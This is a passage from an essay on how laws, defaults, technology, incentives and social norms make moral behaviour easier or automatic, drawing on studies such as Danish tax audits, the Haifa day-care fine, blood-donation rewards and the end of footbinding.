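DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to selective publication. Their result is a good reason to distrust the early enthusiasm for nudging, but it is little help in deciding whether to use a default, such as a pre-ticked box, because the government trials hardly ever tested defaults. Most changed the wording or design of a letter or an email.

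### Processes that act without the person

A default still gives people a decision to make, even if many never make it. Some processes produce the right result whatever the person decides. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's wages and interest directly to the tax authority. An employee who wanted to hide a salary would have to contradict a figure the authority already had. Self-employed people, by contrast, report much of their income themselves.

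Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, measured the difference this makes. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but people had failed to declare around 40% of the income they were left to report themselves. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to correct.

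Differences in honesty alone don't easily explain the contrast. People with a lot of self-reported income may differ from ordinary employees, but the same tax return can include both kinds of income, and evasion was concentrated in the kind that nobody else reported. The answer to the question in the title is therefore mostly "unable". The audits would also have missed some cash payments that left no trace, so the true gap may be larger. This is about as clear a success for moral offloading as the evidence offers, because when someone else reports the income, honest declaration hardly depends on the taxpayer.

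It does depend on the employer, who could agree with a worker to report a lower wage and pay the rest in cash. That is risky in a large firm, where many people see the accounts and any of them could report it. People may also cheat on whatever the process leaves to them. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them they had declared less revenue than other records showed. Many firms then declared more revenue, but they offset 96 cents of every extra dollar by also declaring higher costs, which were harder to check.

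### Designs that block the wrong act

Drivers with ignition locks have a similar way out, because they can borrow a car without one. The larger problem is that re-arrests return to their old level once the lock comes off. Florida required offenders who repeatedly failed the lock's breath test to attend treatment for their drinking. Voas and colleagues (2016), in *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance*, found that re-arrests after the lock was removed were about a third lower among these offenders than among similar offenders who had not been sent for treatment. Nobody assigned the drivers at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the combination is plausible, since the lock can protect other road users while treatment addresses the drinking habit.

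Blocking designs are harder to impose on people who have done nothing wrong. Under American safety rules, most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, observed that drivers of these cars wore belts about twice as often as drivers of 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But the public hated the lock. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting, and many owners had the system disconnected. In October 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring either the lock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

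Most Americans did not wear seat belts in 1974, so the lock enforced a norm they had not yet accepted. States began to require belts by law in 1984, and after years of fines and publicity, more than nine in ten front-seat occupants now wear them. A lock might cause little resentment today, but far fewer people would need it to make them buckle up. Ignition locks for drunk drivers may have lasted because they mostly burden convicted offenders, while everyone else shares the benefit.

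Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or maps to work out the speed limit. If the driver exceeds it, the car sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the driver's foot or reduces its own speed, depending on the model. Drivers can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off, so it is weaker than a lock and closer to a default. Unlike an ordinary default, it comes back on each time the car starts.

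In *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?*, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that a similar system reduced speeding in British trials, but that the drivers who stood to gain most in safety were also the most likely to override it. A system without an override would restrain these drivers too, but it would also hold drivers to the wrong limit whenever the camera misread a sign. It would also remove the freedom to disobey, which some critics of blocking designs consider valuable in itself.

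### Do small fixes displace larger ones?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had themselves worked on nudges, think their field has wrongly concentrated on individual behaviour. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they distinguish policies that try to improve individuals' choices within the existing system (the i-frame) from those that change the system's rules and incentives (the s-frame). They argue that i-frame policies usually achieve little and, worse, draw attention away from taxes and regulation, which suits companies that oppose such measures. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and so encouraged people to think of climate change as a matter of their own habits.

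The best direct evidence for displacement comes from Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). In their experiments, people were less likely to support the tax when they could also choose a green-electricity default. They seem to have hoped that the default would solve the problem painlessly, because the effect went away when the researchers told them how little the default would achieve. Güntürkün and colleagues found much the same mistake in organ donation, where people thought a new default had ended the shortage. Both results suggest that governments should avoid overselling defaults, which is difficult because overselling often helps get a policy adopted.

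Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, replies that governments can use nudges and stronger measures together, and often do. A country can tax carbon and also make green electricity the default. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) offers some support for this side, finding that drawing people's attention to their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Survey opinions are also an imperfect guide to what a parliament will do, and it is very hard to show that a particular carbon tax would have passed if nobody had thought of nudging.

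The distinction between changing a system and nudging individuals is less clear for automatic arrangements than for leaflets or reworded letters. Third-party tax reporting changes the system, and it works because it doesn't try to improve anyone's choices. An opt-out law nudges individuals, but Jansen and colleagues note that passing one can also stimulate funding for transplant services and public campaigns, which is close to the opposite of displacing them. But a government that wants more transplants could pay for those things without changing the default, and the evidence from England and the Netherlands suggests that they may matter more.

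## Lowering the cost and raising the reward of right action

Most good deeds can't be automated, so people still have to choose to do them. They do so more often when the right act is easier, less expensive or better rewarded. Few people object to making it easier or less expensive, but rewards are more controversial because they can weaken the motive they are meant to support.

### Making it easier to be good

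An ignition lock stops drunk people from driving home, while a self-driving car would take them there. In *Software for Moral Enhancement*, Kaj Sotala calls the self-driving car a pure win because its owner can drink without endangering anyone. Sotala also describes GoodGuide, an app that scored products from 1 to 10 on their health, environmental and social effects, sparing shoppers most of the research needed to buy ethically. A search filter could go further by hiding products the shopper considers unethical.

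Wealth has a similar effect on a larger scale. Sotala grew up in a country so rich and safe that stealing or killing never looked like a sensible option, and easily took for granted that people don't do such things. Sotala argues that much of the progress of civilisation consists of making it easier to be moral.

In these cases duty conflicts with interest. Duties can also conflict with one another, and then no amount of motivation helps. The economist Timur Kuran called this moral overload. It occurs when a person's values together rule out every option. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) gives the example of a parent who feels obliged to attend the new neighbours' house-warming party but can't find a babysitter. A baby monitor lets the parent go to the party and still look after the baby.

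Kuran listed other ways to cope. People can make up for a lapse by doing extra later, explain the conflict away, avoid situations where it arises, or revise their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues reply that these mostly leave a "moral residue", the guilt about a duty unmet, and that some are little better than excuses. They would rather add options, following the philosopher Ruth Marcus's principle that people ought to act so that, if they ought to do two things, they can do both. This gives engineers a duty to look for inventions that remove dilemmas. Sometimes money is enough, as with a man Frank describes who believes he should join a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight.

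The larger examples in van den Hoven and colleagues' paper are less convincing than the baby monitor. The paper suggests, for example, that precision weapons could let an army destroy its target without killing bystanders, but concedes that someone would have to check whether they do. Even if they do, a government that expects few civilian deaths may go to war more readily. Invention may also be the wrong remedy. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) points out that many dilemmas result from earlier bad decisions, such as governments' cuts to health budgets before the pandemic.

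A reader of Sotala's essay objected that morality means deciding well when faced with a hard dilemma, and that people need practice before one comes along. On this view, Sotala has described comfort rather than morality, since someone who has never been hungry proves little by not stealing bread. Sotala had anticipated part of this objection, and answered that when good behaviour is easy, more people behave well and everyone is better off, whatever one calls it. It is less clear how comfortable people will behave when times get worse. Sotala thinks safety lets them absorb the norm and the reader thinks it leaves them out of practice, but neither offers evidence. The drivers who went back to drunk driving without their ignition locks don't settle the question, because most of them already had the habit.

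### Reputation

In a village, gossip rewards decent behaviour with little effort, because everyone knows who keeps promises. It works badly among strangers in a city. The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *The End of Privacy, Part 2* (In Due Course) that online ratings are bringing that reward back. Uber drivers rate their passengers, so the best drivers may decline someone who behaved badly on an earlier trip. Before such ratings existed, Heath says, many rooms and cars stood idle because their owners didn't know whom to trust.

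Heath then imagines a score for life in general, with contributions from teachers, employers and former dates. A phone would display the score of everyone in the bar. This would solve an enormous number of trust problems, but Heath finds the idea shockingly intrusive. He admits to a sentimental attachment to the unusual freedom city life has given people to behave badly without anyone knowing. John Stuart Mill thought it monstrous to claim a right to have everyone else behave perfectly. Heath wonders how much of the liberty Mill defended existed only because nobody could supervise people closely enough to take it away. China's government announced plans for such a scoring system, but it has mostly produced blacklists and company records, and there is no single national score for each citizen.

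Better enforcement might also make the moral code more lenient. Suppose other people notice one lapse in ten, and the person loses 20 points of reputation each time. The expected loss per lapse is then 2 points. If a scoring system catches every lapse, a 2-point penalty deters just as well, and keeping the 20-point penalty would make the code ten times as harsh. Heath sees signs of this leniency in the pressure to forgive what people posted online at 17.

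Ratings reward whatever the raters care about, which may not be morality. One of Heath's readers pointed out that buyers' ratings on illegal drug markets drove out dealers who mixed other substances into their drugs, so dealers became more honest with their customers while still breaking the law. People can also manipulate ratings, and the same reader mentioned a pasta kiosk that had ranked among the top restaurants in London.

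### Guilt and shame

People also follow norms to avoid feeling bad. Kaplow and Shavell (2007) credit Adam Smith, among others, with stressing that guilt, the feeling of virtue and other people's reactions all motivate people. Guilt and the feeling of virtue cost the state nothing, so a legislature might hope to spend less on police by relying on them.

Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, use a model of littering to work out when it can. They take guilt to need no audience, whereas people feel shame when others find out. Leaving shame aside at first, a person litters if

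B > G + L + pF

Here B is the benefit of littering, G is the guilt people feel about littering even when it is legal, L is the extra guilt of breaking a law, p is the chance that the police catch a litterer, and F is the fine. In the earlier model of motivation, reward and cost, G would be part of m, while L and pF would be part of r.

In one example, B is 3, the harm to everyone else is 6, L is 1, and passing the law costs 1. The police don't enforce the law, so only guilt can deter anyone.

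| Guilt about littering itself (G) | Without the law | With the law | Effect of the law on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | People litter | People litter | −2 |
| From 2 to just under 3 | People litter | People don't litter | +4 to +5 |
| 3 or more | People don't litter | People don't litter | −1 |

When guilt is low, the law makes people feel worse without stopping them, and when it is high, they wouldn't have littered even without the law. Ayres and colleagues find a similar pattern for policing. With their numbers, the state would have to spend 6 to deter people who felt no guilt, which isn't worth it because their littering does a net harm of only 3. If people's total guilt is 2, spending 2 is enough to deter them, and if it is 3, the state needn't spend anything.

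The law can rely on guilt most where people already think an act is wrong and need only a little more reason to stop. Texting while driving may be such an act, since people in one study rated it the most immoral of a list of common misdeeds that included speeding and littering. Where a rule fails to change behaviour, it may be better to scrap it. Nearly half of New York's bus riders were not paying their fares in 2024. Making buses free would end the evasion and any guilt about it, but someone else would have to pay for the service.

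Shame depends on the chance of being seen, so it should work better against littering in a busy park than against tax evasion. After the act, guilt may lead people to confess, while fear of shame can make them hide what they did. Governments can increase shame by publicising offences. In 1996 the American legal scholar Dan Kahan argued for more penalties of this kind, such as special licence plates for convicted drunk drivers. Eric Posner, another legal scholar, objected that the amount of shame would not match the seriousness of the offence, and Kahan withdrew the proposal a decade later. Ayres and colleagues don't take sides, but note that public shaming could reduce the total amount of shame if it deterred enough people.

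*Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent* (2026) objects that the model treats the whole population as one person, though people differ widely in how guilty they feel. Ayres and colleagues say that a version with a mixed population gives the same results, but a legislature would still have to find out how guilt varies in practice. The paper also objects that a law may change what people later consider wrong. If guilt about littering is 1.5, the law in the example fails at first, because total guilt reaches only 2.5. If the law gradually raises guilt about littering itself to 2, people stop. The evidence that laws can change moral views includes a 1963 survey in which people who saw nothing wrong with heavy smoking said they would change their minds if it became a crime, though people aren't always good at predicting such things about themselves.

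Guilt also depends on how much people expect of themselves. Slate Star Codex's *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* compares being a "good person" to a product that society sells for effort, and that nobody buys if it takes too much effort. Scott Alexander used to give little to charity because giving more would still have fallen short of an unlimited duty. After meeting people who agreed that 10% was enough to feel proud of, Alexander pledged 10%. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted by van den Hoven and colleagues, warns that people who weaken a moral code to escape dilemmas are putting their own peace of mind first. Alexander gave more under the weaker code, but that is one person's experience, and Alexander accepts that a higher standard may be better where a few exceptional people matter most, as in curing cancer.

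### When a reward backfires

In the earlier example of a company where giving to charity has a cost of 6, a reward of 2 raised the share of employees who give from 40% to 60%. That assumed no crowding out. Suppose instead that employees start to see giving as a way to earn the reward, and everyone's motivation falls by 3. Then only the 30% who started at 7 or above still give. If the company withdraws the reward and motivation doesn't recover, only 10% give.

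Whether a larger reward would help depends on how the crowding out works. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes distinguish crowding out caused by the mere presence of a reward from crowding out that grows with the reward's size. If a reward of any size lowers motivation by 3, a reward of 3 restores the share to its original 40% and a reward of 5 raises it to 60%. But if each unit of reward lowers motivation by 1.5, raising the reward from 2 to 4 cuts the share from 30% to 20%. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if they test only one size of reward.

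The most famous example is a fine that Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied in *A Fine is a Price*. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels.

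Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and over the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. At the centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. Parents may have seen the teachers' waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They then went on using the service when the price fell to zero. The other explanation doesn't involve moral motivation. The contract hadn't stated what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. From the fine, they learned that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it ended. The standard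 example of crowding out may therefore be a case of parents learning that they had little to fear.

Ayres and colleagues point out that a rule that relieves guilt benefits the people who would have broken it anyway. By that reasoning, some late parents gained from the fine. The teachers did not, because the money went to the owners.

Other evidence fits crowding out better, but the studies differ on whether the size of the payment matters. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer to questions from an IQ test did worse than those promised nothing, while larger payments improved performance. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes a survey about a nuclear waste site, in which the share of people willing to have it nearby fell from about 50% to about 25% when the question included compensation. The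 amount offered made no significant difference. But this was only a survey, and people might have reacted differently to an actual cheque.

### Paying for blood

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying blood donors would drive away more people than it attracted and lower the quality of the blood. According to *A fair exchange* (2023), the economists Gary Becker and Richard Posner replied that paid donation in the United States was producing more blood per person at the time. But countries differ in many ways besides whether they pay donors.

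*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) reports the first experimental test of whether payment discourages people from giving blood. The researchers invited 262 Swedish students who had not recently given blood to take the health examination that new donors need. Of those offered nothing, 43% agreed, compared with 33% of those offered 50 kronor (about $7), but the difference was not statistically significant. Among women, the share who agreed fell significantly, from 52% to 30%, but was 53% when they could give the money to a children's cancer charity instead. About a third of the men agreed in every group.

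One explanation is that people give partly to show others that they are generous, which is harder to do when they are paid. Letting them pass the money on solves this problem. The result for women is somewhat uncertain, because Mellström and Johannesson had not predicted a difference between the sexes or designed the study to detect one, and the drop was only marginally significant once they adjusted for which faculty the students came from.

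Larger trials with real donations have mostly found the opposite. *Will There Be Blood?*, by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012), examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and included a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, larger rewards increased them more, and the share of donors whom staff turned away didn't rise. However, many of the extra donors came from nearby drives that offered no reward, so total supply rose less than the local figures suggest. In another of their experiments, past donors were more likely to give when offered a gift card worth $5, $10 or $15. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) reports one exception, in which donors who received a surprise gift card after giving were less likely to give again. The card came too late to encourage the first donation, and it may have made donors feel that someone had misunderstood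 their reasons for giving.

In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer (2020) tested rewards on more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland. Offering a lottery ticket increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, while offering a free cholesterol test had no clear effect. In *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) combined earlier experiments and found that incentives made no clear difference to the likelihood of giving blood. This result is a reason not to spend money on incentives, but it doesn't support Titmuss's prediction that they would reduce donations.

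On balance, the evidence is against Titmuss for the kinds of reward that blood services offer, but there is less evidence about cash. The American trials used gifts and gift cards, partly because American rules require a special label on blood from donors paid in cash. In a Swedish trial, paying people about $24 raised the share who got a first COVID-19 vaccine by about four percentage points. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed up the participants and found no harm to their later vaccination, trust or morals.

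### What people read into an incentive

Bowles, an American economist, attributes the mixed results to what people infer from an incentive. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), he argues that they draw conclusions about whoever set it, such as whether that person trusts them or wants to take advantage of them, and about what sort of situation they are in. They take a price as a sign that they are in a market, where it is acceptable to look after their own interests.

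A laboratory experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003), reported in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, supports the point about trust. One player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Some senders could threaten to fine receivers who returned less than requested. Receivers returned most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Threats reduced returns most when the sender also demanded an unfairly large share.

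Bowles compares two public policies that show the same thing outside the laboratory. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year as the year before. Many apparently took the limit as an insult, and some may have started to see sick days as an allowance to use up. A few months later, Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and their use soon fell by about 90%. The government had first run a publicity campaign about litter, so shoppers could see the tax as a reminder of a shared aim. Neither case had a control group, and the two are hard to compare because plastic bags are much easier to give up than days off.

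A reward or penalty is therefore most likely to add to people's motivation when they had little to begin with, when it is large, or when they accept the reason for it. It is most likely to replace their motivation when they had been acting out of consideration for someone and a small, unexplained payment leads them to think they needn't. The Haifa centres could have charged much more. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centres announce a large late fee at the start of the year, with higher charges for longer delays, and that few parents there seem to come late, though nobody had made a careful comparison. The Haifa centres could also have told parents what the teachers did after four o'clock and asked them to be on time.

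## Coordination: what shared rules do that private virtue cannot

A late fee works or fails on each parent separately. In many other situations, what people can do without losing too much depends on what everyone else does, so even a person with a strong conscience may achieve very little.

### Two firms and a river

Imagine two firms that make the same product and draw water from the same river. Each can treat its waste or dump it. If both treat it, each earns 3. If both dump it, the dirty water costs them money and each earns 1. If only one dumps, it can undercut its rival, so it earns 4 and the clean firm earns 0.

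| What a firm earns if it | Other firm stays clean | Other firm pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| stays clean | 3 | 0 |
| pollutes, with no fine | 4 | 1 |
| pollutes, with a fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a fine, a firm earns 1 more by polluting, whatever the other firm does. Two firms that care only about profit will therefore both pollute and earn 1 each, though each could have earned 3 if neither had polluted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

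If one owner stays clean out of conscience while the rival pollutes, the clean firm earns nothing and the rival earns 4, which is more than it would earn if both stayed clean. The rival therefore profits from the owner's restraint. If the clean firm then goes bankrupt and the rival takes over its customers, the river may end up as dirty as if the owner had never tried.

With a fine of 2, a firm earns more by staying clean whatever the other firm does (3 rather than 2 if the other stays clean, and 0 rather than −1 if it pollutes). Both firms therefore stay clean, and each earns 3 without paying the fine. Any fine above 1 would deter pollution if inspectors caught every polluter. If they caught only half, a fine of 2 would cost a polluter 1 on average, which is just too little to deter. The fine also protects the conscientious owner from being undercut, an effect that the simple model of motivation,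 reward and cost left out.

Firms that deal with each other for years may not need a fine. Philipps, in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, points out that long-standing business partners may keep their agreements for fear of losing a lucrative connection. Suppose each firm stays clean until the other pollutes, and pollutes every year after that. Cheating then earns 4 once and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 a year, so a firm gains nothing by cheating if the chance that the two will meet again is at least one in three each year. Cooperation is much harder to sustain with 200 firms on the river, because the others may not know who polluted, and a firm that retaliates by polluting also harms the innocent.

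### Order ethics

The German philosopher and economist Karl Homann built an approach to business ethics, called order ethics, on cases like this one. The "order" is the framework of laws and institutions within which firms compete. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a competitive market, a firm that bears the cost of a moral norm alone loses business to rivals that don't.
2. Nobody can reasonably expect people to keep following a norm that regularly puts them at a disadvantage, and those who do follow it tend to go out of business.
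3. Under competition, then, a norm survives only if following it carries no such penalty.
4. A single firm can't remove the penalty, but a rule that binds all its competitors can.
5. Morality in a market economy therefore belongs mainly in the rules of the game, and firms may pursue profit within them.

The argument is weaker where competition is weaker. Some customers pay more for clean products, and a firm with few rivals can bear some of the cost of acting morally, so the first premise is often only partly true. The fourth premise fails if the rule doesn't apply to every competitor. A fine in one country doesn't affect a competitor in another, and may move the pollution there. Homann accepted that firms regain some responsibility where the rules have gaps, and that they should then press for better ones.

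The law should not rescue people from every prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers would both profit from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so they face the same payoffs as the two polluters. Their customers benefit when cooperation fails, which is why competition law forbids price-fixing. Homann treats competition between sellers as a dilemma that society keeps on purpose.

David Hume had made part of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that justice, by which he mainly meant respecting property, rests on a convention. Two people rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without promising to, and in the same way people leave one another's possessions alone because each gains by doing so if the rest do. A single just act, such as repaying a debt to a miser or a bigot, can be harmful, but everyone benefits from the whole system. In a large society,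 however, people are tempted to break the rules for immediate gain. Hume's remedy was government, which gives a few officials a direct interest in enforcing the rules on everyone else.

Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for protection but would secretly like to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets these selfish wishes against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they didn't have them. Kant did not think this would make the devils morally better. The two polluters could agree to set up the fine, since both would earn more under it and so have a reason to vote for it.

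### The people who make and keep the rules

Each polluter would like it even better if only the other had to pay the fine. The rival would then stay clean, and the exempt firm could pollute and earn 4. Intelligent devils would therefore lobby for exemptions. Nadler's *Expressive law and social norms* describes public choice, a view of lawmaking on which such lobbying is normal. Drug companies support or oppose regulations depending on how they affect profits, and prison guards' lobbies ask for tougher sentences to protect their members' jobs.

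Enforcement has the same weakness. A firm gains an extra 1 by polluting, so an inspector who takes a bribe of half that to ignore the pollution makes polluting profitable again. A second inspector could watch the first, but somebody would have to watch the second. Hume's and Kant's remedies reduce the amount of honesty a state needs, but it's hard to see how they could reduce it to zero.

Until 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York were immune from penalties for parking tickets. Nadler cites a study that found diplomats from countries with very corrupt governments were the most likely to run up unpaid tickets. The diplomats all lived in the same city under the same parking laws, so the difference probably came from habits and attitudes they had learned at home.

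*Contractarian View on Homanns Ethical Approach* (2022) makes a related criticism of Homann, the economist James Buchanan and John Rawls, the philosopher of just institutions. It argues that all three explain why people would agree to a set of rules but largely ignore the constraints people face once the rules are in force.

These objections show that good rules don't make virtue unnecessary. They are weaker against the case for putting morality into rules, because rules change who needs the virtue. Without the fine, every firm has to give up profit every year to do the right thing, and firms that do lose customers to those that don't. The fine shifts most of this burden to a much smaller number of legislators, inspectors and judges. An honest inspector gives up bribes but doesn't lose customers to a dishonest one.

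### When people will act well if enough others do

Now suppose a lone polluter earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because some customers go elsewhere, while the other payoffs stay the same. A firm then earns more by staying clean if its rival is clean (3 instead of 2), but it still earns more by polluting if its rival pollutes (1 instead of 0). So when both firms are clean, or both pollute, neither gains by switching alone.

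A firm's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the other will stay clean with probability *p*, it expects to earn 3*p* by staying clean and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by polluting, so it stays clean if *p* is at least one half. This is an assurance game, in which both firms will stay clean without a fine if each has good reason to believe the other will. In the original game, an unenforced promise is useless because polluting earns more even if the other firm keeps its word.

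Many social norms work like the assurance game. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm depends on people expecting that enough others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). A rule that depends only on the empirical expectation, such as a fashion, is a descriptive norm. A social norm can therefore survive when hardly anyone likes it, and it can collapse when people's expectations change, even if their private opinions of it stay the same.

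### How footbinding ended

For about a thousand years, many Chinese parents bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and bandaged them tightly, which crippled the girls for life. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, tries to explain why the custom mostly disappeared within a generation after emperors had opposed it without success. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero by 1919.

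Mackie argues that parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed nobody would marry them otherwise. Even a family that hated the practice could not safely stop alone. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered as much as the one about daughters, because it guaranteed that the daughters would have men they could marry. Chinese reformers later adopted the method, and one of their societies eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also explained how binding harmed women and told people that the rest of the world did not do it.

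An example with invented numbers shows how the pledges and the publicity could work together. Let *n* be the share of other families who have given up binding. Suppose natural feet are worth 10*n* − 2 to a family, because a daughter with natural feet has more possible husbands as *n* rises. Suppose also that bound feet are worth 5*n*, because they give more status when fewer rivals have them.

- When everyone binds, binding is worth 0 and stopping alone is worth −2, so nobody stops.
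- If 20% of families pledge together, natural feet are worth 0 to them, so they are no worse off than before. They could still gain by breaking the pledge, but it is public, and breaking it would disgrace the family.
- Families outside the group keep binding until *n* passes 40%, the tipping point.
- If publicity about the harm then lowers the value of binding by 1.5, the tipping point falls to 10%. The 20% who have pledged are already past it, so everyone else now has a reason to stop.

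Mackie compares this to a theatre audience in which everyone is standing. Anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, but if a whole column of people sits together, they lose only part of the view and can rest their legs. They also have a good reason to persuade the next column to sit too.

Most Chinese families, however, lived in the countryside, where the societies hardly reached. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed nearly 1,800 elderly women and concluded, according to CNN (2017), that footbinding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and died out when factory-made cloth made that work worthless. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed surveys of about 7,500 women from inland China. Girls who made handicrafts for sale were more likely to have had their feet bound, while girls who knew about the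 government's bans were no less likely. Earlier research they cite found that binding made no significant difference to most women's marriage prospects. Women still believed that it mattered for marriage even as the practice ended, which counts against Mackie's account, because on that account the belief should have kept footbinding going.

Mackie had seen some of Gates's results before publication and replied that the two explanations were compatible, since the societies could have influenced villages indirectly and footbinding ended quickly wherever it ended, as one would expect of a convention. The economic evidence has problems too. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) notes that two analyses of women in Sichuan disagree sharply, one finding that girls who did paid handwork were about 2.5 times as likely to have bound feet and the other only 1.05 times. It tentatively concludes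 that the campaign ended footbinding years or even decades earlier in the cities but made little difference to when it ended in the countryside. That seems about right, and it makes the pledges a plausible example of people escaping a bad convention, though not the reason footbinding ended across China.

### How law changes expectations without force

An unenforced law can serve some of the same purposes as a pledge. The American legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in the 1990s that a law can move a community from one stable pattern of behaviour to another by changing what people expect of each other. In the assurance game, if each firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will stay clean, both pollute. If a new law raises that estimate to 60%, both stay clean, even without a fine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same law would not change either firm's behaviour without a fine.

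Richard McAdams, another American legal scholar, calls this the coordinating power of law. Nadler illustrates it with a "Yield" sign at a crossroads. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, though each would prefer the other to wait. Once the sign requires one of them to give way, the other will drive on, so ignoring it is dangerous even with no police nearby. The law can settle a land dispute in the same way, by indicating which side should give in, if both would rather do that than fight.

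McAdams also thinks that people get information from laws. Drivers can infer from a seat-belt law that legislators consider it dangerous to go without one, and also what their neighbours are likely to think. This can correct mistaken beliefs about other people's opinions. In the American South in the mid-twentieth century, some white people privately doubted racial segregation but kept quiet because they believed nearly everyone else supported it. If people in that position take a law to reflect majority opinion, they can learn from it that others share their doubts.

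It is hard to prove that a law changed anyone's morals, because legislators usually act when opinion is already moving. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, ask whether people clean up after their dogs because cities require it, or whether cities began to require it because people already expected it of each other. They suggest looking for effects that fear of punishment can't easily explain. For example, American law bans some kinds of insider trading but allows people to trade on a secret they happened to overhear. If the ban also reduced trading on overheard secrets, it would probably have changed what traders thought was right, though some might just have misunderstood the law.

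Experiments avoid the problem by changing only the law. *Between law and conscience*, by Kara-Yakoubian, Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, reports four such experiments, which Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*. The 1,053 participants read about people in imaginary countries who did things such as burning a flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping trolley. They judged the same act more wrong, and the person who did it less moral, when told it was illegal. This was true even when the person had broken the law by accident, and even when a totalitarian government had made the law.

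In the fourth experiment, some participants also learned whether local people found the act acceptable. Illegality had its largest effect when local people disapproved too, and no significant effect when law and local opinion conflicted. This is a serious limit, because a reformer who wants to change a norm by law usually faces that conflict. The participants were also rating strangers in fictional countries, whereas a real law can influence people over years. *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* similarly reports, from other experiments, that legislation changed people's moral judgements by changing what they thought was socially acceptable, and did so less when the courts disagreed with it.

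Outside the laboratory, the message in a law can also provoke resistance. Smoking restrictions in the United States came with growing evidence that smoke harmed bystanders, and smokers belonged to every social group, so few people felt singled out. Nadler argues that gun laws are different because many owners see them as an attack on their way of life, and gun sales rise when people expect new restrictions. Many Americans also opposed taxes on sugary drinks because they resented the government trying to influence what they drank.

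### Harmful norms

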